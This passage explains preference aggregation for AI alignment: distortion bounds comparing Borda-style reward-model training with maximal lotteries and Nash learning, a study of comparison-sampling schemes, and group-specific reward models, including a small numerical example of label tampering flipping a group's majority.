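Rules can also be judged by how well their choices serve the average user. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A rule's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the rule chooses, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

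Their model assumes that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model and prefers x to y with probability σ(γ · (u(x) − u(y))), where γ is the same for everyone and sets how reliably choices follow utilities. The developer has unlimited comparisons but sees only the overall win rates. Let

D = (γ/2) · (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ)).

If each user gives one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below D, and maximal lotteries achieve D. For Borda, and so for standard reward-model training without a penalty for drift, the distortion is larger than D and at most D². When γ is large, Borda's distortion is at least about γ, which is twice the value for maximal lotteries.

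If users pick a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99% of comparisons, γ is about 4.6 and D is 2.34. A maximal lottery then guarantees 43% of the best average utility, while the bound for Borda guarantees only 18%.

The proofs show why the gap arises. A user's chance of preferring x to y rises steeply with the difference in utility when that difference is small and levels off when it is large, so a win rate gives only a rough estimate of the difference in average utility, and D measures how rough. A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the best response, so its proof uses this estimate once. A Borda winner may lose to the best response directly and get its score from comparisons with other opponents, so its proof has to compare both responses with those opponents, which introduces the factor D twice.

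A simple example shows why no rule can avoid the loss. Suppose 18.7% of users give one response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the rest give that response 0 and every other response 0.1. At γ = 4.6, each response beats every other 50% of the time. The first response has an average utility of 0.187 and the others 0.081, but no rule can identify it from the win rates.

The results for Borda get worse when the language model must stay close to its starting point. Suppose 95% of users give Z a utility of 1, X 0.22 and Y 0, while the other 5% give Y 1 and both X and Z 0. X has a much higher average utility than Y (0.21 against 0.05) and would win 70% of direct comparisons with it. But Y beats Z 5.9% of the time, while X beats Z only 5.1% of the time, because the minority strongly prefers Y. If the data include Z at least 50 times as often as each of the others, the reward model scores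 Y above X. This does no harm if the language model can learn to write Z, but if it almost never writes Z at the start and the drift penalty prevents that from changing, training moves it towards Y.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with γ, and without limit if the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently. *Nash learning from human feedback*, the training method built on maximal lotteries, keeps the bound D in all these cases. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can get when the compared responses come from the starting model itself, a common way to collect data.

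These bounds are a good reason to prefer Nash learning if the goal is average utility and the population is unknown. They are a weaker reason to prefer it in general, because they describe the worst population, not a typical one. If users never made random choices, Borda's distortion would be infinite and plurality would be the best rule that doesn't randomise, a recommendation Gölz and colleagues consider unnatural.

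The two methods can also agree in cases where they would disagree if raters made no errors. If the raters in Example 1 have evenly spaced utilities of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and γ is 4.6, A wins only 49.7% of comparisons with B. The three raters who prefer A care less about the difference than the raters who prefer B, so they choose against their preference by chance more often. Nash learning then chooses B, as Borda does.

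### Nash learning and narrow majorities

A maximal lottery can move from always choosing A to always choosing B when a majority changes by one rater. Nash learning in practice is gentler. The developer trains a language model to win comparisons against versions of itself, with a penalty for drift whose weight is τ. On a prompt with two responses, if a share p of raters prefers X to Y, the ideal result multiplies the old odds of X against Y by

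e^((p − 1/2)/τ).

Standard training multiplies the odds by (p/(1 − p))^β. With β = 10 and τ = 1/40, the two methods react equally to a narrow majority. When p rises from 49.8% to 50.2%, the odds grow by about 17% under both.

Standard training and Nash learning differ near unanimity. The rise from 98% to 99% multiplies the odds by about 1,100 under standard training but by only 1.5 under Nash learning. This advantage comes from using win rates directly instead of log-odds and has little to do with following majorities. The calculation assumes that the developer knows p. In practice a network has to predict p for pairs that nobody compared, and shared parameters can spread errors to these predictions too.

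### The 2025 comparison of sampling schemes

In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested several ways of choosing pairs to compare and of scoring the results. They simulated noisy comparisons between 100 items with random true values, then measured how closely each method's scores correlated with those values.

With about 550 comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry scores did better than counting wins. Tournaments that match items with similar running scores did better still. The best of these, which picks the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain, outperformed the other methods over most comparison budgets. Above 15,000 comparisons, comparing every pair equally often and counting wins clearly did best. Bradley–Terry with random pairs needed about 20,000 comparisons to match it.

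This last scheme, which the paper calls "Borda–Copeland", is a Borda count over a round-robin tournament and doesn't use Copeland's majority contests. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same comparisons would give the same order, so the advantage probably comes from even coverage of the pairs.

The study provides evidence that the choice of pairs matters as much as the formula for scoring them. It provides little evidence on which rule is more robust to disagreement, because every simulated comparison reflects the same true values. Matching items with similar scores could even do harm when raters disagree, because the fitted order may no longer follow the Borda scores.

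### Separate models for groups with different values

All the rules so far give every user the same response or the same lottery. If the three raters who prefer A and the two who prefer B belong to recognisable groups, a developer could serve A to one group and B to the other. Everyone would then get their first choice, which is impossible with a single ranking.

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to build such systems. Developers can group raters by demographics or by patterns in their labels and fit a reward model to each group. They can also skip the grouping and fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed win rates. The system can then show several answers, pick the model that suits the user, or choose one at random.

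Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the distortion bounds to groups. Their method trains one policy that takes a user's groups into account, and its distortion approaches the bound D for every group at once as the data grow. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the policy may choose, that group's distortion approaches 1, meaning almost no loss. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst case is no better than before.

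They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. This means the group got roughly 93% of the best average utility it could get from a single lottery, up from 78%. The result is encouraging, but coffee is an easy case because people don't mind if strangers get a different one.

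The main drawback is the amount of data required. The error in a group's comparisons shrinks with the square root of the number of raters in it, so a group that makes up 5% of the population has about 4.5 times the error of the whole. Overlapping groups make this worse if each combination gets its own model, because ten yes-or-no traits produce up to 1,024 combinations. The method of Brodkey and colleagues avoids separate models by learning all groups together, and the data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The developer still has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to.

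Small groups are also easier to attack. Suppose a group supplies 500 of the 10,000 labels on a pair, and 54% of labels favor X over Y, both in the group and overall. If attackers replace 50 of the group's labels, chosen at random, with votes for Y, support for X falls to 53.7% overall but to 48.6% in the group, which reverses the group's majority.

Tailoring answers to groups or individuals can also narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views, and Halpern and colleagues report calls to limit it. Some disagreement always remains within a group. If its members split over A and B as the raters in Example 1 do, the developer still has to choose between Borda's answer and the majority's.
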